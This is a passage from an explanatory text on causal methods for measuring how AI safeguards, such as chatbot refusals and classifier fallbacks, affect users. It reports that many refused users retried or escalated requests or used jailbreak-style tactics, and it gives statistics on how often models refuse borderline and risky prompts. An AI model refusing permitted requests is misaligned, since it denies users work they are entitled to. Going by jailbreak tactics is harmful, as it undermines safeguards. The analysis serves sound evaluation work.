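A log is more informative when similar users were treated differently because of chance or timing rather than something about them. For example, a language model samples its words partly at random, a request can score just above or just below a cut-off, and an update can reach one platform before another. Economists call such events natural experiments. They can both remove hidden confounding and restore some overlap, but only for users whose treatment the event could have changed.

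### One model, one prompt, two answers

A language model picks each word at random from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, the model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. Kireyev's RAW study uses this variation to estimate whether refusals drive users away.

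The data come from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The treatment W is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal, as classified by another language model, and the outcome Y is 1 if the user then sent another message. Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01 for risk, because refusals occur among those prompts. The study covers 15 models, four of which appear in two samples. Thirteen of the resulting 19 model-sample combinations had enough data for a precise estimate.

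RAW estimates the average effect on the refused conversations, not conditional effects. Its main method is augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW), not the R-learner. AIPW averages pseudo-outcomes like the DR-learner's instead of regressing them on covariates. For each refused conversation, it compares what the user did with a prediction of what the user would have done after an answer. It then corrects these predictions using the answered conversations, giving the most weight to those with prompts that the model usually refuses.

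For example, one request for a story about characters from the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten GPT-4 Turbo conversations. The model refused nine times and answered once. In one refused conversation, the user had a predicted 29% chance of sending another message if the model answered. The user left, which suggests that the refusal made them less likely to continue. But the user who got the answer also left, despite a predicted chance of 37%. Correcting for that prediction error more than cancels the refusal's apparent harm in this pair.

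| Model | Sample | Effect of a refusal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
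| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven combinations, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six show no clear effect. For some models, the estimate changed a great deal once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. Koala-13b's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal before the adjustment, but only 3 points less likely after it. People who write risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so part of the raw gap comes from their habits rather than the refusal.

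The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from unusually persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, which makes the model try again, and 78% of the non-empty ones repeated or escalated the refused request. Treating each conversation as independent would give an interval of +6.0 to +10.3, and refusals would seem to attract people. But accounting for users who appear more than once makes the standard error more than six times as large.

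Sending another message is a poor sign that a user is satisfied, even where the estimates are precise. Across the 13 combinations, users retried the request in 58% of non-empty messages after a refusal and tried jailbreak-style tactics in another 20%. Kireyev therefore treats the negative estimates as a lower bound on how much satisfied engagement was lost.

Llama-2-13b-chat, the strictest model, refused 68% of risky prompts and was among the hardest to measure. Nearly half of its prompts had estimated propensities above 0.9. The interval around its estimate of −24.5 points is 23 points wide, and trimming the extreme propensities changes the estimate to −18.0.

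The GPT-4o results come closest to a conditional effect. The loss from a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample drawn entirely from risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the loss depends partly on who is using the model. That is plausible, but the two intervals overlap. If the samples are independent, the 95% interval for the 4.7-point difference runs from about −0.5 to +9.9, which includes zero.

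### How robust the RAW estimates are

Kireyev also calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to erase each result. In six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched conversations. The better-supported three are GPT-4, where the odds would have to differ by a factor of 6.3, the November version of GPT-4 Turbo (3.3) and GPT-4o in general traffic (3.2). The other three, Vicuna-33b, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, exceed that threshold only in a crude comparison that matches prompts on their risk score and ignores their content. AIPW also finds no clear effect for the last two.

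Errors in the refusal labels are a smaller worry. Between 24% and 51% of the labelled refusals would have to be mistakes of the most damaging kind to erase the seven clear effects, if the predictions for answered conversations stayed the same. A second judge disagreed with 5% to 20% of the labelled refusals. When Kireyev used the second judge's labels throughout, six of the seven effects remained clear, although the intervals for these estimates don't account for repeated users. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose estimate shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

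### Random only for the exact input

If two users send the same input to the same model with the same settings and only one is refused, the difference is due to chance. The input includes everything the model reads, such as earlier messages and the platform's hidden instructions. This reasoning does not necessarily apply to inputs that are merely similar.

In one of RAW's matched pairs, Vicuna-13b refused to write something "bad" for a user cursing at neighbours but wrote something "harmful" for a user destroying someone else's house. The two prompts have very similar embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. But the prompts ask for different things, and that difference could affect both the model's reply and the user's interest in continuing.

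Close matches are also scarce. Vicuna-13b's 537 refusals produced 61 pairs matched on content and risk, and GPT-4's 884 produced 330. The AIPW estimates use all the conversations, including the many refusals with no close match. In ten of the 13 combinations, a model given only the embedding and the risk score assigns a higher refusal propensity to a random refused conversation than to a random answered one at least 87% of the time. Much of the variation in refusals therefore comes from the prompts, and the main estimates depend on adjusting for them correctly.

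The argument is strongest for the nearly verbatim pairs. For the November version of GPT-4 Turbo, the estimate from these pairs is −11.7 points, close to the main estimate of −13.4. For the January version, it is −3.3 points, with an interval from −7.2 to +0.6, compared with a main estimate of −9.8. Chance refusals therefore support the November result much better than the January result.

Identical prompts raise a different problem, because they often come from one person. In the three largest samples, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address. This removes differences between people, but it changes what the outcome means. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time, every refused user pastes it into a new conversation until the model answers, and every answered conversation continues. RAW would then give an effect of −100 points, although nobody left the service.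 A company that can identify its users should instead measure whether they return in any conversation.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much variation the sampler provides. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures and with different random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (a refusal, a partial answer or a full one). At the highest temperature alone, 13% to 24% of prompts did so within five attempts.

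Responses varied mostly on borderline requests. Of the 112 copyright-related prompts, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to each prompt agreed. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. Chance refusals may therefore show what happens when a model won't reproduce a copyrighted passage, but they show very little about refusals to people who mention self-harm.

### Replaying the logged inputs

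A company can use the sampler's randomness more directly than RAW does, because it may have the exact inputs. It can run each logged input through the same version of the model 100 times, without showing anyone the replies. The share of replies that are refusals estimates the propensity for that input. Users whose inputs have the same propensity are comparable even if the inputs are about different things, because chance alone determined which of them got a refusal.

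The analyst can use this share as ê in the R-learner instead of predicting refusals from an embedding. With 100 replays, chance error in ê would be about 5 percentage points at a propensity of 0.5, which shrinks the estimated effect by only about 1% under the earlier formula for nuisance errors. τ(x) can then depend on any covariates that interest the company. Inputs that the model refuses every time still contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

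The replay has to reproduce the hidden instructions, settings and retrieved documents. It also helps only where chance affects the decision. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score adds no random variation. Some of Fable's fallbacks may involve chance, because Anthropic's safeguards can also block a response after the model has started writing it. Two identical requests could be treated differently if only one of the sampled responses contained restricted content.

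### Comparing requests on either side of a cut-off

When a classifier applies a fixed cut-off, requests that score just below it can still resemble those just above it. Analysts use this in a regression discontinuity design. For a score S and a cut-off c, the effect at the cut-off is

τ_c = (mean outcome as S approaches c from above) − (mean outcome as S approaches c from below).

This design requires the average outcomes with and without the safeguard to both change smoothly with the score at the cut-off, c. A jump in the recorded outcomes at c must then come from the safeguard. The design fails if another measure starts at the same cut-off or if users can steer their scores. On Fable, editing a flagged message often gets it under the cut-off, so requests just below c may include second attempts by persistent users. The analyst should compare the scores of first attempts.

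*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applies such a design to 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the user. User reports could still get a low-scoring comment deleted, and other systems could spare a high-scoring one, so the study divides the jump in the outcome at the cut-off by the jump in the share of comments deleted. In an invented example, if that share jumps from 10% to 60% and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion is −0.06/0.5 = −0.12. This estimate applies to comments that Facebook deleted only because they scored above the cut-off.

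In the week after a deletion, users with no recent violation posted 4.6 fewer comments than similar users just below the cut-off, who posted 13 on average. Facebook also took action against 0.12 fewer of their later comments, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the cut-off. Over 28 days, the reduction in these interventions was 0.19, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.29, while the estimated loss of comments had fallen to 2.0. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discouraged rule-breaking for longer than it discouraged commenting. The 28-day interval for comments runs from a loss of ten to a gain of six, which makes that conclusion less certain.

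Deletions also affected other people. In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, a deletion led to 13.2 fewer later comments and 0.95 fewer interventions. Among everyone except the person whose comment Facebook deleted, the reductions were 7.4 and 0.88. Longer threads showed no clear effect. An analysis of a safeguard in a shared workspace would miss effects like these if it assumed that intervening on one user doesn't affect the others.

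Hiding a comment had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. But these estimates are for comments at the lower cut-off, and hiding might matter more for worse comments. Comments just below the higher cut-off were already hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment alone.

### Noise in the score

Measurement noise in the score can also make assignment partly random. Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, studied 11,306 South African patients with HIV. Patients were eligible for immediate treatment if their count of certain immune cells measured below 350. Because laboratory measurements are noisy, two patients with the same true count could fall on different sides of that cut-off. Using a method that relies on this noise, the researchers estimated that immediate treatment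 raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 21. The usual comparison at the cut-off gave 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 25, but it assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the measured count.

Eckles and colleagues warn against using the probability that a second measurement would fall below the limit as the propensity in an R-learner. In their setting, this probability depends only on the first measurement, so patients with the same probability generally fell on the same side of the limit. The valid propensity depends on the true count, which nobody observes. For a classifier, the equivalent of the true count would be how dangerous a request really is, regardless of incidental differences in wording.

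### Fitting an R-learner around a cut-off

Giving the R-learner the score as an ordinary covariate doesn't work either, because every treatment residual would be zero. Leaving the score out produces usable residuals among requests near the cut-off, but assumes the score is unrelated to the outcome within that band. Eckles and colleagues note that this assumption rarely holds in real data.

A compromise is to keep a narrow band of scores and let both nuisance models use the score only through a straight line. The height and slope of the line can depend on the other covariates x. Suppose that, within the band,

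Y = a(x) + b(x)(S − c) + τ(x)W + ε.

For each x, subtract the best straight-line prediction of Y from Y, and the best straight-line prediction of W from W. The terms a(x) and b(x)(S − c) drop out, leaving

outcome residual = τ(x) × treatment residual + noise.

The analyst can then minimise the R-loss as before. The treatment residuals aren't zero, because a straight line can't reproduce a jump. If scores are evenly spread across the band, the line predicts 0.5 at the cut-off and 1.25 at the upper edge, so the residuals of treated requests range from +0.5 to −0.25. These predictions aren't probabilities, and Nie and Wager's guarantee doesn't cover this use of the loss. The straight-line approximation generally improves as the band narrows.

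The average squared treatment residual is 0.0625, compared with 0.25 in a coin-toss experiment, so the analyst needs four times as many users inside the band for the same precision. The analyst has already discarded everyone outside the band, and splitting the remaining users into subgroups makes the shortage worse. *Leveraging Covariates in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) estimated separate effects for large and small counties in Head Start, an American programme for young children. This left fewer observations for each estimate and made the results less precise. *Modified BART for Learning Heterogeneous Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) uses sums of small trees to estimate how effects at the cut-off vary with other covariates, but it also relies on assumptions to handle the lack of overlap.

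Sometimes a request passes the cut-off but doesn't get the safeguard, perhaps because the user has turned automatic switching off. The company can then estimate the effect of the replacement model itself by using the request's side of the cut-off as an instrument. An instrument changes who gets a treatment, is unrelated to how users would otherwise fare, and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

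Nie and Wager left an R-learner with instruments to future work. Syrgkanis, Lei and Oprescu (2019), in *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Instruments*, provide an orthogonal loss that allows for hidden confounders. They applied it to an experiment with 4 million users of the travel site TripAdvisor, which offered a random subset of them an easier way to sign up as members. Because the offer was random, the method could estimate how membership affected engagement even though users chose for themselves whether to join.

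### Updates that reach some platforms first

An update can change how a safeguard treats requests that are far from the current cut-off. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on August 6, 2026. Its help page lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and other cloud platforms as still awaiting the update. Until they receive it, a question about a blood test could trigger a fallback on those platforms but not on Anthropic's own apps or developer platform.

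A difference-in-differences design compares how much each platform changed between the weeks before and after the update. Comparing the platforms directly would mix the update's effect with differences between their customers, and a before-and-after comparison alone would include everything else that changed. The following completion rates for everyday health questions are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
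|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's developer platform (updated) | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Cloud platforms (not yet updated) | 66% | 69% | +3 points |

If both rates would have risen by 3 points without the update, its effect is +9 points. Suppose it cut the fallback rate on these questions by 68 points, from 80% to 12%. If it affected completion only by avoiding fallbacks, each avoided fallback raised the chance of completion by 9/0.68, or about 13 points.

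The comparison should leave out the consumer apps, where a flag can lead to a different treatment. The assumption of equal changes could also fail because Anthropic announced the update publicly. The announcement may have drawn biologists back to the updated platform, and they may have better results than its earlier users.

Lu, Nie and Wager (2019), in *Robust Nonparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation*, adapted the R-learner to this design. Their method allows the mix of recorded covariates to change over time on each platform, though it can't correct for unrecorded changes. Let G be 1 on the updated platform and T be 1 after the update, with g(x) and t(x) the probabilities of each for users like x. If platform and period are unrelated given the covariates, the treatment residual becomes

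(G − g(X))(T − t(X)).

The analyst also subtracts the estimated differences between platforms and between periods from the outcome, then fits τ(x) by minimising the squared error as usual. When platform and period are related, the analyst uses a more complicated residual.

The average square of this residual is g(1 − g)t(1 − t), which is at most 0.0625 and falls to zero when g or t is 0 or 1. Each kind of user must therefore appear on both platforms in both periods. Lu and colleagues proved that a constant effect can be estimated as precisely as if the nuisance functions were known, provided that the nuisance errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) and other conditions hold. They expected a similar guarantee for varying effects but didn't prove one.

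The roll-out lets Anthropic estimate the effect of diversion on requests that the old classifier flagged and the new one doesn't. Anthropic can find these by running both classifiers on the same requests. At launch, Fable diverted almost all biology questions, so the log held few undiverted health questions for comparison. The update adds many, but none about virology, which Anthropic still diverts under the new classifier.

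### Finding experiments inside a complicated rule

Many routing rules combine several scores, account flags and exemptions, so there is no single cut-off to examine. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) presents a method that works if the analyst has the rule's inputs and can run the rule. Let A(x) be the probability that the rule recommends the treatment at inputs x. The approximate propensity score at x is the limit of the average of A over a ball around x as the ball shrinks. If the rule always recommends treatment on one side of a boundary and never on the other, the score is 0.5 wherever the boundary is smooth, because the boundary splits a small ball centred on it roughly in half.

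The analyst first puts the inputs on a common scale, then draws many random points within a small distance of each user's inputs and runs the rule on each point. The share of points that get a recommendation approximates the score. The analyst keeps only users whose share is strictly between 0 and 1, which includes users near any part of the boundary and any whom the rule treats at random. The analyst then estimates the treatment's effect by using the recommendation as an instrument and controlling for the share. Narita and Yata suggest trying several distances to check that the result doesn't depend on the choice.

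Narita and Yata tested the method on American relief funding for hospitals during the Covid pandemic. A formula decided which hospitals were eligible, and eligibility raised funding by about $14 million on average. A simple regression estimated that each extra $1 million let a hospital take in 5.58 more Covid patients. Using eligibility as an instrument without the new control reduced the estimate to 3.25. With the control, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, which they interpret as little or no effect. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between hospitals.

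For a safeguard, the company should draw the random points around the numbers that enter the final rule, such as the classifier scores, because random points around an embedding may not correspond to anything a person would write. If part of the rule is random with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the R-learner can use those probabilities as e(x). Where the rule is deterministic, the result is usually one average effect along the boundary. Estimating an effect at every point is possible in principle, but Narita and Yata consider it hard in practice when the rule has many inputs.

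### Users far from the cut-off

Narita and Yata also prove that if the approximate propensity score is 0 or 1 throughout a region, one can't determine the average effect of the recommendation there from the data without further assumptions. In the earlier invented log, a fallback lowered task completion by 5 points in borderline conversations and by 30 in virology. If the rule diverted all the virology requests, a comparison at the cut-off could show the 5-point drop but would provide no evidence of the 30-point drop.

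Any estimate for virology would be an extrapolation, and its reliability depends on how quickly the effect might change with the score. Suppose that the cut-off is 0.5, virology requests score 0.95, and the analyst assumes that the effect changes by at most 2 points for every 0.1 of score. The effect on virology would then lie between −14 and +4. The true value of −30 is outside that range, and the analyst could not tell from the cut-off comparison that the assumption was wrong.

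## Checking the estimates against experiments

A randomised trial is the most direct way to check an estimate from a log. The company randomly assigns the safeguard to some users, measures the effect, and compares it with the estimate. No published study appears to have done this for an R-learner and an AI safeguard. Researchers have made similar comparisons for advertising, social influence and job training, with mixed results.

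### Advertising and shared links on Facebook

When Facebook tests an advertising campaign, it randomly divides the intended audience into a test group, which may see the ad, and a control group, which can't. Some people in the test group never see it either, because they don't log in or because another advertiser wins the auction to show them an ad. An analyst with no control group would have to compare the people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. Comparing users with and without a safeguard has the same weakness, because an automated system chose who got the safeguard.

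Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, ran both analyses on 663 experiments with a median of 7.3 million users. For the analysis without a control group, they adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely each person was to respond. They used a version of double machine learning that combines a propensity model with an outcome model, and also an older method that matches people on their propensity. The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which seeing the ad raised the response rate.

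| Response | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Many experiments measured several responses, which gave 1,673 comparisons. The double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's in about 75% of them. Adjustment brought the estimate closer to the trial's in about four-fifths of cases, but it usually left a large error. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the model, because the auctions used details that Facebook didn't keep. Errors tended to be larger when most of the test group had seen the ad, which left fewer people for comparison.

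Eckles and Bakshy (2017) had much better results on the same platform in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. In their experiment, Facebook randomly hid some links that people's friends had shared. Seeing a friend share a link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it themselves. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with people who hadn't come across the link.

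| Adjustment | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Age and gender, plus earlier shares from the same website | 8.9 |
| More than 3,700 measures, mostly of past sharing | 7.4 |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 |

Adjusting for age and gender alone removed little of the bias. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how often each person had previously shared links from the same website. This did not help for websites that few people had shared before, and every adjusted estimate for the least popular fifth of websites remained badly biased.

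The large effect also made this an easier test. The best adjustment underestimated by about 9% how often people would have shared the link without seeing it, which matters little when seeing the link multiplies sharing by nearly seven. With an ad whose true lift is 5%, the same error would produce an estimate of 15%. In group A of the two-group example, where 70% of users would do well without the switch, it would make a harm of 10 points look like one of about 4.

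A safeguard's effect is probably closer in size to that of an ad than to that of a link shared by a friend. The best covariate for a safeguard log may also be a record of the same behaviour, such as how often a user has triggered the classifier before, though this won't help with a user's first crisis. The bias may run in a different direction than it does for ads, because Facebook shows ads to people who are likely to respond, whereas a distress classifier selects people who are likely to fare badly. A company can store the few inputs to a routing rule much more easily than Facebook could store the details of billions of auctions.

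### Job training and the spread of effects

Both Facebook studies tested average effects. An R-learner estimates how the effect varies, which is harder. An old dataset on job training shows that these estimates can be badly wrong even when the average looks right.

In the 1970s, an American programme called National Supported Work assigned training at random to people with very poor job prospects. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced its control group with people from general surveys and found that the statistical methods of the time mostly failed to recover the trial's results. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern methods. In the most widely used part of the data, which has 185 trainees, the trial shows that training raised yearly earnings by $1,794 on average. With 15,922 survey respondents as the comparison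 group, several of the modern methods came close to that figure.

They then estimated conditional effects with a causal forest, a tree-based relative of the R-learner.

| Range of estimated effects | Trial's control group | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| All trainees | −$236 to $3,817 | −$5,667 to $7,102 |
| After trimming for overlap | −$218 to $4,324 | −$2,877 to $5,758 |

With survey respondents as the comparison group, the method estimated that training had lowered the earnings of more than a quarter of the trainees. The trial's data show almost no sign of that. After trimming, the survey-based estimates roughly agreed with the trial's. With a different survey as the comparison group, the estimated conditional effects were further from the trial's, even after trimming.

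A company should therefore not trust its estimates of τ(x) just because their average matches a trial. But the job-training data are a harsh test, because the survey respondents were mostly older, better educated and far better paid than the trainees. Users with and without a safeguard at least come from the same service and appear in the same log.

### R-loss, calibration and ranking

Without a trial, an analyst can still test an estimate on held-out users.

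The analyst can check whether the effect varies detectably by comparing the R-loss of the fitted τ(x) on these users with that of a single effect for everybody. In the two-group example, the expected R-loss is 0.2275 for the true effects and 0.2301 for the best single effect. If τ(x) doesn't have a lower R-loss than the single effect, the differences it estimates between users may be noise. The R-loss still can't be used to detect hidden confounding.

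Calibration is about whether the predicted effects are the right size. The analyst sorts the held-out users by predicted effect, divides them into groups, and estimates the average effect in each group, for instance by averaging the DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes. Suppose four equal groups give the following results.

| Predicted effect (points) | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect among held-out users | −2 | +3 | +7 | +12 |

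A straight line through these points has a slope of 0.46, whereas accurate predictions would give a slope of 1. The model ranks the groups correctly, but the differences it predicts between them are about twice as large as those measured in the experiment, which often happens when a flexible model has fitted noise. A company that relied on it would greatly overestimate the benefit of withdrawing the safeguard from the first group.

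Sometimes only the ranking of users matters, for example when a company has enough reviewers to help just a tenth of flagged users. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) proposes a family of measures called RATE for such cases. The analyst ranks users by predicted benefit, takes a given share from the top, and calculates how much more the safeguard helps those users than the average user. RATE is a weighted average of this difference over all shares. In the two-group example, the top half is group B, whose effect of +20 is 15 points above the average of +5. The difference falls to zero when the share includes everyone, and weighting all shares equally gives a RATE of 10.4 points. A random ranking would give a RATE of about zero.

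RATE can evaluate any ranking of users, however the company produced it. An analyst could use it to compare the R-learner with the classifier's own score, which ranks users by apparent risk and may be a poor guide to who benefits. The 2021 paper found no significant evidence of varying effects in two medical trials, but robust evidence for some campaigns in a large marketing trial. Because RATE depends only on the order of users, it would miss an error that made every prediction 10 points too high, which a calibration check would catch.

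### Checking a confounded estimate on the same log

Calibration and RATE both compare predictions with an estimated effect among held-out users. If that estimate comes from the same log, it has the same bias as the predictions.

In the earlier example of a hidden crisis in group A, the switch appears to lower the rate of good outcomes by 10 points but actually raises it by 5. We assume that group B has no hidden confounding.

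| | Predicted effect | Effect among held-out users in the log | Effect in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −10 | −10 | +5 |
| Group B | +20 | +20 | +20 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated on the log, but in a trial the calibration slope would be 0.5 and the error in group A would be obvious. An evaluator using only the log would even reject a better model, because its correct prediction of +5 for group A would appear to be off by 15 points.

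A fairly small trial could expose this error. If the company switched a random half of 1,000 users in group A, it would measure the effect to within about 6 points, which is normally enough to rule out an effect of −10 points. Showing that the switch helps takes more users, about 2,600 for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Cui and Yang (2026), in *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study*, turn the comparison into a formal test. The analyst divides the trial's participants into groups, for example by the propensity that the log implies for them. For each group k, let D be the trial's difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated participants, s its standard error, and P the average effect that the log-based model predicts. The test statistic is

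T = Σ [ (Dₖ − Pₖ) / sₖ ]².

If the predictions are right, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. With two groups, T would then exceed 6 by chance only 5% of the time. In a trial with 1,000 users from each group, the error in group A would add about 27 to T.

The test treats the model as a black box, so an outside evaluator could run it without access to the log. The log must be much larger than the trial, so that chance errors in the predictions are negligible, and the trial must cover the same kinds of user as the log. The test can miss errors that cancel out within a group. A failed test could mean hidden confounding or a badly fitted model, and Cui and Yang offer a second stage to help distinguish the two.

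### Outcomes that the safeguard cannot affect

An analyst without a trial can look for hidden confounding by estimating an effect that must be zero, usually the treatment's effect on an outcome from before the treatment. Statisticians call such an outcome a placebo outcome or a negative control.

In the job-training data, Imbens and Xu estimated the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the true effect was zero. The trial correctly showed no effect. With survey respondents as the comparison group, every method estimated that the training had greatly reduced those earnings, and trimming didn't fix the problem. This failure means that several methods probably came close to the right average in the same data by luck. A study of Massachusetts lottery players passed the same kind of test, which was much more demanding there because the study had six years of earnings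 from before each win.

For a safeguard, the analyst could run the R-learner using whether each user had a good week before the decision as the outcome, after removing that week's data from the covariates. Suppose users in the hidden crisis were already 20 points less likely than others to have a good week. They make up 80% of switched users in group A and 13.3% of the rest, so the switch would appear to have lowered the previous week's rate by about 13 points.

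The main estimate may still be right if the placebo test fails, because the previous week's outcomes may be the missing confounder, and the main analysis can adjust for them. Passing the test doesn't rule out confounders too recent to have affected last week's outcomes, such as a crisis that began this morning.

A company can also use a placebo treatment by running a new classifier silently for, say, two weeks before connecting it to the safeguard. A flag can't affect anyone during that time. If flagged users still fare worse than unflagged users with the same covariates, the covariates don't account for everything the classifier picks up, and an analysis of the live safeguard would have a similar bias. This check uses the actual outcome, so it could detect bias even from a crisis that began hours before the flag. It would miss confounding from choices users make once the safeguard is live,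 such as turning it off.

### Correcting a large log with a small trial

A trial of a few thousand users is usually too small to estimate τ(x) in detail, but it can help correct estimates from a log of millions. The R-learner converges to τ(x) + b(x) in the log, where b(x) is the confounding bias, and to τ(x) in the trial. Subtracting the trial estimate from the log estimate therefore gives an estimate of b(x), at least for the kinds of user that appear in both.

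Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, do this in two steps. The analyst first estimates the contrast from the log, using any method. Then, for each trial participant, the analyst calculates

Z = Y · (W − e) / (e(1 − e)),

where e is the trial's known probability of treatment. In a coin-toss trial, this is 2Y for treated participants and −2Y for the others. Each Z is a very noisy number, but its average at x is exactly τ(x). Subtracting the log's estimate from Z and fitting a straight line in the covariates to the result gives the correction to add to the log's estimate.

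The method works even for users unlike anyone in the trial, provided that the bias follows the same line for them. Suppose the trial includes only users with distress scores from 0 to 5, and in that range the log's estimate is too low by 1 point for each unit of score. The line then adds 10 points at a score of 10. If the bias grows three times as fast above 5, the log's estimate is actually 20 points too low at that score, so the corrected estimate is still 10 points too low. Checking whether the bias follows the line above 5 requires trial participants with scores in that range.

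Kallus and colleagues tested the method on a Tennessee trial of small school classes with 4,218 pupils. They kept a random sample of rural and inner-city pupils as the small trial. They then made a confounded dataset from the remaining pupils by discarding the small-class pupils with the better test results, which made small classes look worse than they were. The corrected estimates were consistently closer to the full trial's estimates than those from either dataset alone.

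Wu and Yang (2022), in *Integrative R-learner of heterogeneous treatment effects combining experimental and observational studies*, build the correction into the R-learner. They fit the effect τ(x) and the bias b(x) together but penalise them separately, so the analyst can allow a complicated effect while assuming that the bias is smooth or depends on few covariates. With enough data, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the trial alone, and the analyst doesn't need to know beforehand whether the log is confounded.

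These corrections assume that users with the same covariates have the same average effect in the trial and in the log. *Multi-Study R-Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Across Studies* (2023) compares the integrative R-learner with a version designed for studies whose effects differ. A more cautious option is to use the log only to make the trial's estimates more precise. The QR-learner, from *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data*, still recovers the true effects when the outside data don't match the trial, but only for the population the trial covers.

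Privacy rules may prevent a company from linking trial results to users' histories. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (Aloui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the trial's outcomes, with no covariates. A neural network generates a stand-in for the hidden confounder, and the method adjusts its predictions until their overall distributions, with and without treatment, match those of the trial's outcomes.

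In the hidden-crisis example, a trial across both groups would show an average effect of +12.5 points, while the estimate from the log is +5. The trial's outcomes alone can't show whether the log estimate is off by 15 points in group A only or by 7.5 points in each group. The method relies on its assumptions to distinguish these cases, including the assumption that the hidden confounder is unrelated to the recorded covariates. This is hard to believe when the confounder is distress, which is presumably more common among users with an earlier distress flag.

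### Who takes part in a trial

Two trials show that researchers can randomise what chatbots do with real people over weeks, and also how limited the results can be.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. An analyst who had only the log might conclude that heavy use harms people, although lonely people may simply use a chatbot more. The trial didn't randomise the amount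 of use, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The other trial came closer to testing a safeguard. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to contact people who had posted toxic comments. Some of the 893 participants talked to a chatbot designed to make them reconsider, while a control group did not. Many of the conversations looked promising, and 21% of participants reflected on their own behaviour to some extent. But the researchers found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the next month compared with the control group, so a company that judged the chatbot by its transcripts would have been too optimistic.

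Foote and colleagues got responses from only 12% of the people they contacted, and participants with a history of hostility were less likely to have a positive conversation. The researchers suspect that the chatbot worked best with people who were already unlikely to post toxic comments. A trial of a crisis response could have the same problem if it required consent in advance, because the people in the most trouble may be the least likely to sign up.

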